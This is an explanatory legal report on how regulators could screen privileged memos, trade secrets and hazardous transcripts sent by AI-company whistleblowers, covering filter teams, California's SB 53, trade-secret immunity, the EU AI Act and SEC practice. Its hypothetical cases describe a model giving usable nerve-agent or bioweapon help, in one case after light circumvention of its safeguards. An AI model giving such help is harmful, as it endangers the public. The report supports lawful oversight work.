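# Filter Teams and Screening Protocols for Sensitive Material Received from Whistleblowers

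## What a filter team does and why reports from insiders need one

A filter team, also called a taint team or privilege team, is a group of reviewers, separate from an investigation, who decide which documents its investigators may see. US federal prosecutors use filter teams mostly after a search, so that the people prosecuting a suspect do not read the suspect's legal advice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, also uses them for documents from whistleblowers. A regulator of AI companies would need a similar method, because a file that proves a danger can arrive in the same folder as files the regulator should not read freely, keep or pass on.

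Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes her employer has misled the public about a model. She sends the regulator a folder of about 400 files. One is a table of test results showing that the model gave usable help with making a nerve agent, although the company had announced that the model passed its safety tests. Another is a memo in which the company's outside lawyer advises the directors on whether they must disclose the result. A third is a technical file on the training method, which no competitor knows, and a fourth contains full transcripts of the tests, including the model's answers about the nerve agent. The rest are emails and notes she copied because they were in the same directory. The regulator needs the table, but if it handles the memo, the training file or the transcripts carelessly, it could ruin its own case, injure the company or endanger the public.

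### One document, from arrival to release or retention

The regulator in this example is the receiving body, the office to which a whistleblower sends a report. Its case team is the group of investigators and lawyers who will act on the report and must not see protected material. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii described a filter team as people from the investigating agency and the prosecutor's office who are "walled off" from the prosecution team. The company is the holder of the privilege in the lawyer's memo, meaning it has the right to assert the memo's secrecy.

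On arrival, the whole folder should go into quarantine, where it stays unread, with access restricted and logged, until someone decides who may review it. For electronic files, quarantine depends on permission settings and on people using the right channel, and both can fail. In a letter to Senator Ron Johnson, the Department of Justice (2026) described two such failures in special counsel Jack Smith's investigations of Donald Trump. In June 2023 an employee discovered that the review software let investigators open documents that the filter team had not yet sorted, and asked the contractor to fix the settings at once. In August the National Archives emailed a senior investigator that 54 spreadsheets of White House text messages were ready. Within 45 minutes he had downloaded them and was sending extracts to colleagues, apparently without any filter review. The letter is one administration's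 account of its predecessor, which it accuses of "weaponization", though the department drew the timings from emails that it attached.

The filter team then needs to know what to look for. Pearce, a Justice Department lawyer, advises in training slides that the case team should supply the facts of the investigation and the names of known lawyers and spouses, and that communication should run one way. In practice, however, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, case teams often answer the filter team's questions during the review, so the two groups are not fully separated. Smith's filter team dealt with this by appointing a coordinator through whom all messages had to pass.

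A reviewer searches the engineer's folder for the outside lawyer's name, finds the memo, and reads as much of it as she needs to classify it. If she decides no protection applies, a filter team lawyer approves its release to the case team. If she decides it is privileged, she stores it apart from the cleared files and records the decision. If a document's status is unclear, it may go to a judge or to the privilege holder's lawyer, who can object.

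Deciding what to do with a retained memo is difficult. The *Justice Manual*, the Department of Justice's rulebook for federal prosecutors, tells prosecutors who search a lawyer's premises to return privileged documents to the lawyer from whom agents took them. That rule doesn't settle where the engineer's memo should go, because she supplied it but the company owns it. The regulator also cannot safely destroy the memo if a prosecution may follow. Pearce points out that prosecutors remain responsible for evidence that their filter team holds, including evidence that helps the defendant, and the filter team may itself have to give that evidence to the defence.

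The table of test results should meanwhile reach the case team quickly. Smith's filter team described its goal as giving investigators as much relevant, non-privileged information as possible, and this part of the work is easy to neglect. Pearce's list of common failures includes material that nobody reviewed and material that nobody passed on, as well as accidental spillover to the case team. For a safety report, the first two may be worse, because the warning stays in quarantine while the danger continues.

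### Three harms that need different controls

Taint is the harm done to a case, or to the people working on it, when those people see material they were not entitled to use. A court may suppress evidence or disqualify the prosecution team, as the Department of Justice warned in its letter to Senator Johnson. If the regulator's lead lawyer reads the memo and learns which of the company's defences its own adviser thinks weak, the company can later argue that her best questions came from the memo, and she will struggle to prove otherwise. The memo does not taint the case if its only reader is a government lawyer who will never work on that case. Filter teams exist to control taint by keeping the people who review such material separate from those who work on the case. A privilege holder may still object to any official reading its legal advice, and courts disagree about how far to trust government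 reviewers with it.

The training file poses a different risk because it is proprietary content, which includes trade secrets and other commercially valuable confidential information. Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work, are also proprietary content, since anyone who has them can run the model. The regulator's investigators can read such material without causing harm, and may have to if the training method caused the danger. The company is harmed if the material reaches a competitor, a contractor with other clients, or the public through a records request. Keeping it from the case team would achieve little and might hide evidence. It is more useful to restrict where copies go and what readers may do with them, through confidentiality terms, conflict-of-interest checks and an accurate count of copies.

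The transcripts are hazardous content, information that could help someone cause serious harm if it spread, whoever owns it. They are still dangerous when a filter team holds them, and an ordinary filter review can increase the danger because it adds a second group of readers, a software platform and its backups. Smith's filter team went through several million documents on a platform that an outside contractor managed. Such a platform is suitable for sorting office email but poorly suited to storing instructions for a nerve agent. Here the regulator has to cut the number of readers and copies. One or two specialists could open the transcripts on a machine with no network connection and write down, for everyone else, what the model did. The instructions are just as dangerous if the company gives up its privilege or licenses its trade secret.

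Some files belong in more than one category. The weights of a model that gives such help are both proprietary and hazardous, so they need both sets of controls. A filter team finds only what its instructions tell it to find. The procedures in the Smith investigations covered legal advice and lawyers' case preparation but not the constitutional protection for members of Congress in their legislative work, although the text messages included exchanges with 44 senators and representatives. Reviewers whose instructions mention only lawyers could likewise clear the engineer's transcripts without further review.

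### What the law protects

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court said the privilege encourages clients to speak frankly, which helps lawyers give sound advice and leads more people to obey the law. Upjohn, a drug company, had sent its foreign managers a questionnaire about suspected payments to officials, and the IRS demanded the answers. The Court held that the privilege covered the answers because employees well below the top often have the facts that a company's lawyers need. If the engineer's folder includes notes of what she told the company's lawyers in an internal inquiry, those notes may therefore record the company's privileged communications, even though the words were hers.

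Under *Upjohn*, the privilege extends "only to communications and not to facts". Litigants often misread that line, according to the law firm McGuireWoods in *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025). Its example is a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited the line in seeking the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. A lawyer's discussion of the test results does not make them privileged, so the regulator may use the table or ask the company what the tests found. The lawyer's memo about the results stays protected, unless it falls under the exception for communications made to further a crime or fraud. A filter team may therefore have to ask whether the directors sought advice on their duties or help with a deception, and the memo alone may not answer that question.

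The engineer cannot waive the privilege by sending the memo. In a solvent company, the power to waive it belongs to management, usually the officers and directors, as both sides agreed before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985). That power passes to new managers when control of the company changes, and the Court held that in a bankruptcy it passes to the trustee. After a lawyer refused to answer 23 questions about a failed brokerage, the regulator in that case asked the trustee to waive the privilege, and he did. A law that protects the engineer from retaliation does not give her the company's power to waive the privilege.

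Work product is material prepared by or for a party or its lawyer in anticipation of litigation. It need not contain communication with a client, and an engineer may have written it at a lawyer's request, so a search for lawyers' names can miss it. Its protection is more limited than attorney-client privilege because an opponent can obtain ordinary work product by showing a substantial need for it and no other way to get the equivalent without undue hardship. The Court in *Upjohn* held that this showing is not enough when the document reveals a lawyer's thinking.

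Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because competitors do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unlike a privilege, it does not generally stop investigators from reading or relying on the information. Classification is a government's decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security. A reader needs both a clearance and a need to know, so an uncleared filter team may not open a classified file even to find out what it is. An employer cannot waive classification.

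### How volunteered material differs from seized material

Prosecutors developed their filter practice around searches. Before prosecutors search a lawyer's premises, the Department of Justice requires senior approval, a warrant that is as specific as possible, and a decision on who will review the documents. It also encourages prosecutors to give the lawyer copies, where that will not obstruct the investigation, so that the lawyer can make specific claims of privilege. Since 2019, courts have strengthened the position of privilege holders. Steinberg and Veile (2022), in *As White Collar Action Ramps up in 2022*, found some consensus that holders should be able to challenge a filter team's decisions before documents reach the prosecutors.

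Almost none of this is in place when the engineer's folder arrives. No warrant limits it to certain dates or subjects, and no judge has looked at the plan for reviewing it. The constitutional limits on searches generally bind only officials and people acting for them, so an employee who copies files on her own initiative needs no warrant. If a regulator writes back asking for the rest of the directory, she may then count as acting for the regulator, and the limits could apply. There may also be no filter team yet. According to *Mutiny for a Bounty*, a 2024 law review article by Strauss and Grundfest, almost all that is public about the SEC's practice is that staff set up a team once they know that a whistleblower's documents raise privilege issues. Someone therefore has to notice the problem before there is a team, and may notice it by reading the memo.

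The company may not know that an insider has shared the memo, and if so, it cannot object. In a search, a holder who disagrees with the filter team can correct its mistakes, but when an insider volunteers the material, the team's first decision may be the only one for months.

Asking the company would fix that but put the engineer at risk. If five people received the memo, a letter asking whether the company claims privilege over it narrows the search for the source to those five. Pearce recommends involving the holder's lawyer "if possible", which it often will not be early in a whistleblower case. The SEC guards against a similar exposure much later in the process. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the SEC's 2026 enforcement manual tells staff to be open about the investigative file with the people they propose to charge, but excludes material that implicates whistleblower information.

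Insiders also tend to send too much, because they cannot be sure which file will persuade a stranger and may get only one chance to copy anything. Strauss and Grundfest give the example of a lawyer who supports a tip with a mass of law firm documents, some of them privileged and unrelated to the tip. After a search, reviewers can set aside whatever falls outside the warrant. The engineer's regulator has no warrant to go by, so it has to work out what her concern is and which of the 400 files it needs to test that concern.

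## Where AI safety reports go now, and what the law says about secrets in them

As of late 2026, the United States has no single office for safety reports from AI company employees. An engineer in California can write to the state's Attorney General, a federal regulator such as the SEC, or a member of Congress. She can also use the online reporting tool, open since November 2025, of the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. The laws behind these routes mostly limit what her employer may do to her, and contain much less about how the recipient should handle a lawyer's memo, a training file or a transcript about nerve agents.

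### California's two laws

Most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California. The main protection for their staff is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law and AI. The section bars employers from retaliating against employees who report a suspected breach of any law or regulation to a government agency or a manager. But it exempts an employer's action against employees who violate lawyer-client confidentiality or the confidentiality of trade secrets. The engineer's company would break the law if it dismissed her for reporting a false and unlawful safety claim, but it could argue that it dismissed her for sending the lawyer's memo and the training file.

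California added a second protection in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on the most capable AI models that took effect in January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. While the bill was pending, LawAI praised a broader draft that included contractors and unpaid advisers. A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

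The act sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which Ganz and Koch (2026) give in *AI Whistleblowing Law* as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Their guide comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Ganz and Koch object that the act also requires the harm to occur in one of a few listed ways. Help with a chemical weapon is on the list, so the engineer's table of test results could qualify. It could also qualify because the act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

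SB 53 also exempts such a report from California's public records law, so a competitor cannot obtain the training file through a records request. The Attorney General may share the report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. These rules don't specify who should open the report, and they don't require the Attorney General to consider the risk of disclosing legal advice.

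### The trade-secret immunity, element by element

The owner of a trade secret can sue a person who wrongfully discloses it, and prosecutors can bring charges. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a whistleblower immunity from such lawsuits and charges under federal and state trade secret law, but only if the disclosure meets all of the Act's conditions.

The disclosure must be made "in confidence". Sending the training file to a regulator through its reporting channel should meet this condition, but posting the file online or copying a journalist on the report would not.

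The disclosure must go to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney. The engineer may therefore show the training file to her own lawyer and ask whether the regulator needs it. The European AI Office is not part of a US federal, state or local government, so on its face the immunity does not cover a file she sends there.

The disclosure must also be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The engineer needs only a suspicion. The "solely" requirement is harder to meet when an employee has taken far more than the report requires. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee had carried boxes of documents out of his office and given documents to his lawyer. He asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss his employer's trade secret claim. The court refused because it could not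 yet tell which documents he had taken or whether he would use them for anything besides reporting or investigating a suspected violation.

Even when a disclosure meets every condition, the act's protection has limits. The act does not excuse breaking into a system to get the file. It does not affect attorney-client privilege, including any that covers the lawyer's memo. Its immunity applies to trade secret claims, so an employer may try to sue for breach of a nondisclosure agreement instead. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but an employee can't be sure in advance that a court will refuse.

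### When the danger breaks no law

Both section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity depend on a suspected violation of law, and some serious dangers from AI may involve none. In LawAI's example, which is close to the engineer's, tests show that a model gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon if they make a little effort to get around its safeguards, and the company releases it anyway. If no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who tells the government. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of the same problem in an open letter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

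SB 53 has narrowed this gap in two ways. It protects some reports of danger even when the company has broken no law, and it requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. An employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own plan is now reporting a suspected violation of law, so section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity are available to her. Dangers outside the act's list are still a problem. LawAI gives the example of a model that can guide a terrorist in building conventional explosives, which could kill hundreds of people but are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

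New York and Illinois protect reports of danger more broadly. New York's labour law covers an employee who reasonably believes that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois requires a good-faith belief in such a danger. Sayidali and colleagues name only New York as an exception to the pattern in most state laws, but the Illinois wording that LawAI quotes does not require a legal violation either. New York generally requires employees to try to tell their employer before going to a public body. There are exceptions, for example when the danger is imminent and serious or when the employee reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence.

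Neither state's law changes the federal trade-secret immunity. An engineer in Chicago who reports a dangerous but lawful model might be protected from dismissal and still face a trade-secret claim over the test file she attached. She could lower that risk by describing the danger without the file, but the regulator would then have less evidence to check.

### The European AI Office and Article 78

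EU trade secret law is more permissive. A 2016 directive excuses a person who discloses a secret to reveal misconduct or wrongdoing, as well as illegal activity, if she acts to protect the general public interest. The AI Office's reporting tool is narrower because it is for suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The tool encrypts reports and lets the office ask anonymous senders questions. Ganz and Koch, who advised on the channel, describe it as the world's first to specialise in AI.

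A separate EU directive protects whistleblowers from retaliation. The AI Act extended it to reports about breaches of the act, starting on 2 August 2026 according to the Commission. The directive leaves existing rules on legal professional privilege and classified information in place, so an employee who sends the AI Office a lawyer's memo cannot count on the directive to excuse that disclosure.

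Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, as well as public and national security interests and classified information. They may request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk and use their powers, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

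These duties only partly fit a whistleblower's folder. The limit on requests does not cover what an insider sends unasked. Deleting data promptly protects the training file but conflicts with the need to keep evidence for a later case. Article 78 also does not name legal advice among the things to protect. It sets out the results a screening procedure would have to achieve but leaves the AI Office to work out the steps.

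### The federal bills and what has happened to them

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 as S.1792 (House companion H.R.3460), would create a federal protection specifically for insiders at AI companies. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, Congress or a manager with authority to act. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a July 2026 analysis from AIWI and CARMA by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, the bill would protect reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

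That second category would close much of the gap, but it applies only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete this condition. An employee would have to show both the danger and the company's failure, and because the bill does not define an appropriate response, the company could point to even a cosmetic one. The condition would also encourage insiders to send more sensitive material. Suppose the engineer's company added a filter after the nerve agent result and reran one test. To show that this was inadequate, she might need the transcripts and the training file, the files she has most reason to leave out.

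In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. Congress was still arguing over the defence bill's contents in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push to add stricter controls on chip exports. The standalone bills, S.1792 and H.R.3460, will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law first. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats hold majorities in both chambers.

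The second federal proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it for public comment on 4 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Section 113 would bar retaliation against an employee or contractor for "any lawful act" in reporting an "AI violation". An employee who suffers retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive them.

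The draft defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or operation of AI. That leaves out breaches of state law and dangers that break no law. Section 113 may still cover some of those dangers, because it cross-references the whistleblower provisions of federal civil service law, which protect disclosures of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. But Congress wrote those provisions for government employees, so a court would have to decide whether an AI company's engineer can rely on them.

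The word "lawful" could limit protection for reports that include secrets. The 2016 immunity does not cover the engineer if she discloses a trade secret without suspecting a violation of law. Her employer could then argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that section 113 does not protect it.

Section 113 has no rule on how officials should store, read or share what they receive. Section 112 of the draft, which requires outside audits of large AI developers, exempts audit reports and their supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law. That exemption would cover the nerve agent transcripts if an auditor gave them to the government in support of an audit report, but not if the engineer sent them under section 113. The agency would then have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold them.

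The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee when it was introduced in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill that proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bills could be combined in time for a floor vote in December. Section 113 can become law by this route only if one of the bills includes it.

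The draft could also weaken the position of employees in California. For three years it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws of general application. Section 1102.5 would remain in force because it applies to employers of every kind. SB 53 is at greater risk. Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would federalise the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If California's duties were removed, an employee could no longer base her report on a breach of them. The FRONTIER Act would create federal duties that might replace them, so the order in which Congress passes these measures matters to whistleblowers.

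### Proposals for a reporting office

LawAI argues that any federal law for AI whistleblowers should set up a hotline or name a government office to receive and process their reports. There is precedent in railroad and trucking safety laws, which often direct an agency to create a process for reporting security problems. A named office would give nervous employees an obvious place to go and get their reports to people equipped to assess them.

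LawAI also says the office could address companies' worries about secrecy. If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of the rival's employees. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. LawAI proposes protecting reports about a wide range of dangers but, if companies object, limiting the protection to reports made to the designated office. It would prefer an agency that already handles AI security information, and it suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, assuming the Trump administration would keep the Biden administration's reporting requirements for AI developers.

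LawAI does not consider one drawback of an exclusive channel, which is that the employee has no other protected recipient if the office ignores her report. S.1792 and the U.S. House of Representatives draft instead protect reports to several kinds of agency and to any member of Congress. That gives her alternatives, but it may also put copies of a hazardous file in several offices, some of them with no secure place to keep it. The wider choice seems better for a table of test results, and the single office seems better for the transcripts.

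AIWI and CARMA have taken conflicting positions on protecting whistleblowers who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, who also co-wrote that analysis, advise against the idea in their guide of the same month because it has no precedent in the United States. The guide's position is safer for hazardous content. Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information from their proposal, but a company's nerve agent transcripts may well be unclassified, and nothing in the proposal would keep them out of a protected public disclosure.

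Most of their other amendments concern retaliation. They would fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue per violation, include lost equity in back pay, and presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation. They would also adopt a ban, modeled on an SEC rule, on nondisclosure agreements that discourage reporting, because such agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them.

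Gitau and colleagues want S.1792 amended to protect outside researchers who test models under a written agreement with the developer. These researchers may know that a developer reported its results selectively, but S.1792 would leave out many of them because they work through partnerships and have no employment or paid contract with the developer. Their files may contain the developer's secrets, their own organisation's test methods and dangerous model outputs. With the amendment, a receiving body would have to handle confidential information from two owners in one submission.

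Ganz and Koch recommend that the receiving agency have technical AI expertise, or ready access to it, and systems that keep both the information and the whistleblower's identity confidential. They also want anonymous reporting and fixed deadlines, and they cite the EU whistleblower directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. An agency would need the technical expertise for screening too, because a reviewer has to understand a transcript to judge how dangerous it is.

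Their guide does not describe how an agency should separate privileged, proprietary or hazardous material from the rest of a report. The provisions of SB 53, Article 78 and section 113 described above impose confidentiality, control onward sharing or forbid retaliation, but they do not specify how to separate the material, who should do it or which parts the case team may see. The California Attorney General, the AI Office or a federal agency would have to write its own procedure.

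## Deciding what to accept: privileged documents sent to the SEC

The SEC accepts reports from insiders, including lawyers, under whistleblower rules it approved in 2011. Strauss and Grundfest count at least 207 people who have shared more than $1 billion in awards. The engineer could report to the SEC if her company had misled investors about the nerve agent result. The public knows only part of how the SEC would then handle the lawyer's memo in her folder.

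### From the tip form to the filter team

A whistleblower normally files through the SEC's online Tips, Complaints and Referrals (TCR) System. The form asks how she obtained her information and tells her to identify, as precisely as she can, anything that came from a lawyer or from a communication where a lawyer was present. Her answer can warn the SEC before anyone opens an attachment, but only if she recognises that the material may be privileged. The engineer would probably flag the outside lawyer's memo, but she might not think to mention notes she wrote after the company's lawyers interviewed her.

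The SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), a public guide for its enforcement staff, describes the next steps. Staff assess tips for reliability, detail and possible violations of securities law. Tips that seem "credible, probative, and substantive" usually go to an office or specialised unit for closer review. That office may open a matter under inquiry, which is a preliminary look at the facts. Staff should normally close the matter or turn it into an investigation within 60 days. The threshold for opening one is low because the purpose is to gather more facts, but a senior official must approve it.

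If the SEC is already investigating the company, a credible tip generally goes to the staff on that investigation. This is the worst destination for the engineer's memo, because those staff are the case team. Investigators may also find a tip themselves, since the Manual encourages them to search the TCR System before important decisions such as opening a matter. The SEC required these searches until it revised the Manual in February 2026. The Manual's instructions on handling tips don't include a privilege check at any of these steps.

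The evidence for a filter team comes from outside the Manual's instructions on tips. Strauss and Grundfest took their description of the SEC's practice from a 2021 handbook for practitioners. Outsiders cannot tell who decides that a whistleblower's documents raise privilege issues, or whether that happens before or after an investigator has opened the file. Some tips may bypass the team, because whistleblowers' lawyers who used to work at the SEC appear to pass many successful tips directly to enforcement attorneys.

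A filter team that did receive the memo could take its legal test from the Manual. The SEC suggests questions for testing a privilege claim, including who wrote the document, who received it, whether the client wanted business advice, and whether staff could separate any part without revealing the legal advice. These questions are meant for testimony, where a witness can answer them. A filter team with a whistleblower's copy may have little evidence except the document itself.

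The Manual also describes a strict test for the crime-fraud exception. Most courts require a factual basis for finding probable cause that someone committed a crime or fraud and that the communication furthered it. It is normally not enough that the communication might be evidence of the fraud. If the memo only records the lawyer telling the directors that their announcement was false, it probably stays privileged. If the directors had asked him for wording that would hide the test result from investors, the exception might apply.

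### Which information earns an award

When sanctions exceed $1 million, the SEC pays an eligible whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects, provided she supplied "original information". Information generally does not qualify if she obtained it through a communication covered by attorney-client privilege (17 CFR 240.21F-4(b)(4)). This exclusion covers an engineer who received a lawyer's email as well as the lawyer who wrote it. The SEC explained in 2011 that consulting lawyers helps people comply with securities law, and that paying lawyers to reveal those consultations could undermine this benefit.

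The SEC can still pay for privileged information if the disclosure was permitted under the SEC's rules for lawyers, the applicable state's rules of professional conduct, or "otherwise".

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to write rules for lawyers, now known as Part 205. They apply to lawyers who practise before the SEC on behalf of an issuer, broadly a company with publicly registered securities. A lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately, the lawyer must report it to the board or one of its committees.

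Part 205 also allows her to go to the SEC without the company's consent, but does not require it. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary for one of these purposes:

- to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors;
- to prevent the company from committing perjury or fraud in an SEC investigation or proceeding;
- to rectify a material violation that has caused, or may cause, such injury and in which the company used her services.

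The award rule is little help when a memo arrives. The SEC applies it when someone claims a share of the money from a successful case, possibly years later, and it does not bar staff from receiving or reading anything before then. The rule also covers only attorney-client privilege, and Strauss and Grundfest point out that it has no equivalent exclusion for what people tell doctors or priests. They could not establish how the SEC treats advice privileged under foreign law.

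### An in-house lawyer's tip, document by document

Suppose the engineer's company is publicly traded. One of its in-house lawyers, licensed in California, helped write an annual report claiming that the model had passed its safety tests. She later sees the nerve agent result. She tells the chief legal officer and then the board's audit committee, but the company does not correct the report. She sends the SEC the table of test results, her memo to the chief legal officer explaining why the claim is false, and a memo about an unrelated patent dispute from the same folder.

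The table records facts, not legal advice, so the case team can have it. She still needs permission to send it, because a lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers much more than privileged communications.

Her memo to the chief legal officer is privileged. Part 205 would probably let her disclose it if the false claim could cost investors a substantial amount, since the company used her services to make the claim. But Part 205 covers only financial harm to the company or investors and fraud on the SEC itself. If the model endangered thousands of people but investors stood to lose little, she would have to rely on her state's conduct rules, which commonly have an exception for preventing death or serious injury.

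The patent memo fits none of the exceptions. She would earn nothing for it, but it is now in the SEC's files, and a filter team has to find it and keep it from the case team.

If the SEC collects $20 million, her award would be between $2 million and $6 million, but accepting it could be risky. Strauss and Grundfest consider California's rules among those inconsistent with Part 205. The SEC maintains that Part 205 prevails and that a lawyer who complies with it in good faith is safe from state discipline. If a court disagreed, California could discipline her for a disclosure that the SEC had invited and paid for. Commentators also generally think that a lawyer who takes a bounty for reporting a current client is probably violating ethical standards, whichever rule allowed the report.

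Even if Part 205 protects the lawyer who sent the memo, she cannot waive the company's privilege. The SEC would probably argue that Part 205 also lets it use the memo as evidence, but Strauss and Grundfest see a substantial risk that this argument would fail. A filter team should therefore not release the memo merely because the lawyer was allowed to send it.

### Documents that reach the SEC by mistake

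Section 4.2 of the Manual covers privileged documents produced by accident. For example, a company that hands over 50,000 emails under a subpoena may overlook one from its lawyer. Two legal rules shape the SEC's response.

American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rule 4.4(b) requires a lawyer who receives an email to promptly notify the sender if she knows or reasonably should know that it was sent inadvertently. Most US jurisdictions have a similar rule, and some impose further duties.

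Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an inadvertent disclosure to a federal agency does not waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error.

The SEC tells staff not to assume that an accidental production waives privilege. They should consult their supervisors and the agency's Professional Responsibility Counsel, and generally notify the producing party's lawyer promptly. Before returning or deleting a document, staff should get a written promise that the producing party will keep a copy until the matter ends. The party must also acknowledge that versions may remain on the SEC's backups. If it claims privilege, staff should require a privilege log, which lists the withheld documents and the grounds for withholding them. *New SEC Enforcement Cookbook Serves Up A More Transparent Wells Process* (2026),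 a commentary by the law firm Debevoise, suggests that the SEC wants the copy kept in case staff later challenge the privilege claim.

Little of this works for the engineer's memo. She sent it on purpose, so there is no mistake to report under Rule 4.4(b), and the SEC's lawyer would be notifying the engineer herself, since she is the sender. According to the ABA's comment, the rule does not address documents that the sender may have obtained improperly. Notifying the company instead would reveal that someone inside had copied its legal advice.

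Rule 502(b) does not fit either, because it protects a privilege holder that discloses material by accident. The company did not disclose the memo, and it cannot promptly rectify a disclosure it does not know about. Whether or not the company meets the conditions of Rule 502(b), it keeps its privilege because an employee cannot waive it.

Returning the memo to the engineer could make her position worse. The SEC would have to ask her to promise to keep a copy of her employer's legal advice until the investigation ended. If the company found that copy, it could use it against her. She also could not write a reliable privilege log, because she may not know why the directors sought the advice or who else received it.

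The Manual comes closer in one instruction, under which staff should ask their supervisors and the Professional Responsibility Counsel whether to take additional steps if the producing party does not hold the privilege. This could apply to an audit firm that accidentally hands over a client's legal memo. But the instruction covers only accidental disclosures and does not list the additional steps.

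The Manual also notes that in some states a lawyer's duties may depend on whether she knew about the mistake before she read the document. Those rules, too, concern accidents, but the same caution makes sense with whistleblowers. If the engineer has written on the form that one attachment is from a lawyer, an investigator who opens it anyway will struggle to argue later that he didn't know it might be privileged.

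### Documents produced without a privilege review

Section 4.2.1 covers a party that wants to hand over documents before checking them for privilege, without waiving its privilege claims. Staff may accept the documents if doing so will help the investigation, usually under the SEC's model agreement. The party keeps sole responsibility for identifying privileged material. It also promises not to argue that the SEC tainted its investigation or litigation by receiving or using documents that turn out to be privileged.

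According to Strauss and Grundfest, the 2017 Manual's version of this procedure had SEC filter teams carry out the privilege review. The 2026 section leaves that review to the producing party and does not mention a filter team.

The engineer could sign such an agreement, but it would be of little use to the SEC because the company holds the privilege and could still argue taint. Only the company could make a useful promise, and asking for one would reveal that the SEC had the documents. The agreement would also make the engineer responsible for identifying the privileged files, which she is poorly placed to do.

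The company might not learn of the memo until the investigation is nearly over, if at all. Under the Manual, staff should be open about the investigative file once they have sent a Wells notice, a warning that they intend to recommend charges, but there is an exception for confidential material. Debevoise finds it unclear whether the confidentiality of whistleblower complaints covers only what the whistleblower supplied or anything that might reveal who she is. Staff could withhold the engineer's memo on either reading, and the company would not know that it had a privilege to assert.

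### Strauss and Grundfest's case against the SEC

Part 205 provides that it governs when it conflicts with a state's standards for lawyers. Strauss and Grundfest argue that Congress never authorized the SEC to override state confidentiality rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act directed the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers, including a duty to report violations up through the company. The Act did not mention privilege, and courts generally want a clear statement before reading a federal law to change the balance between federal and state power.

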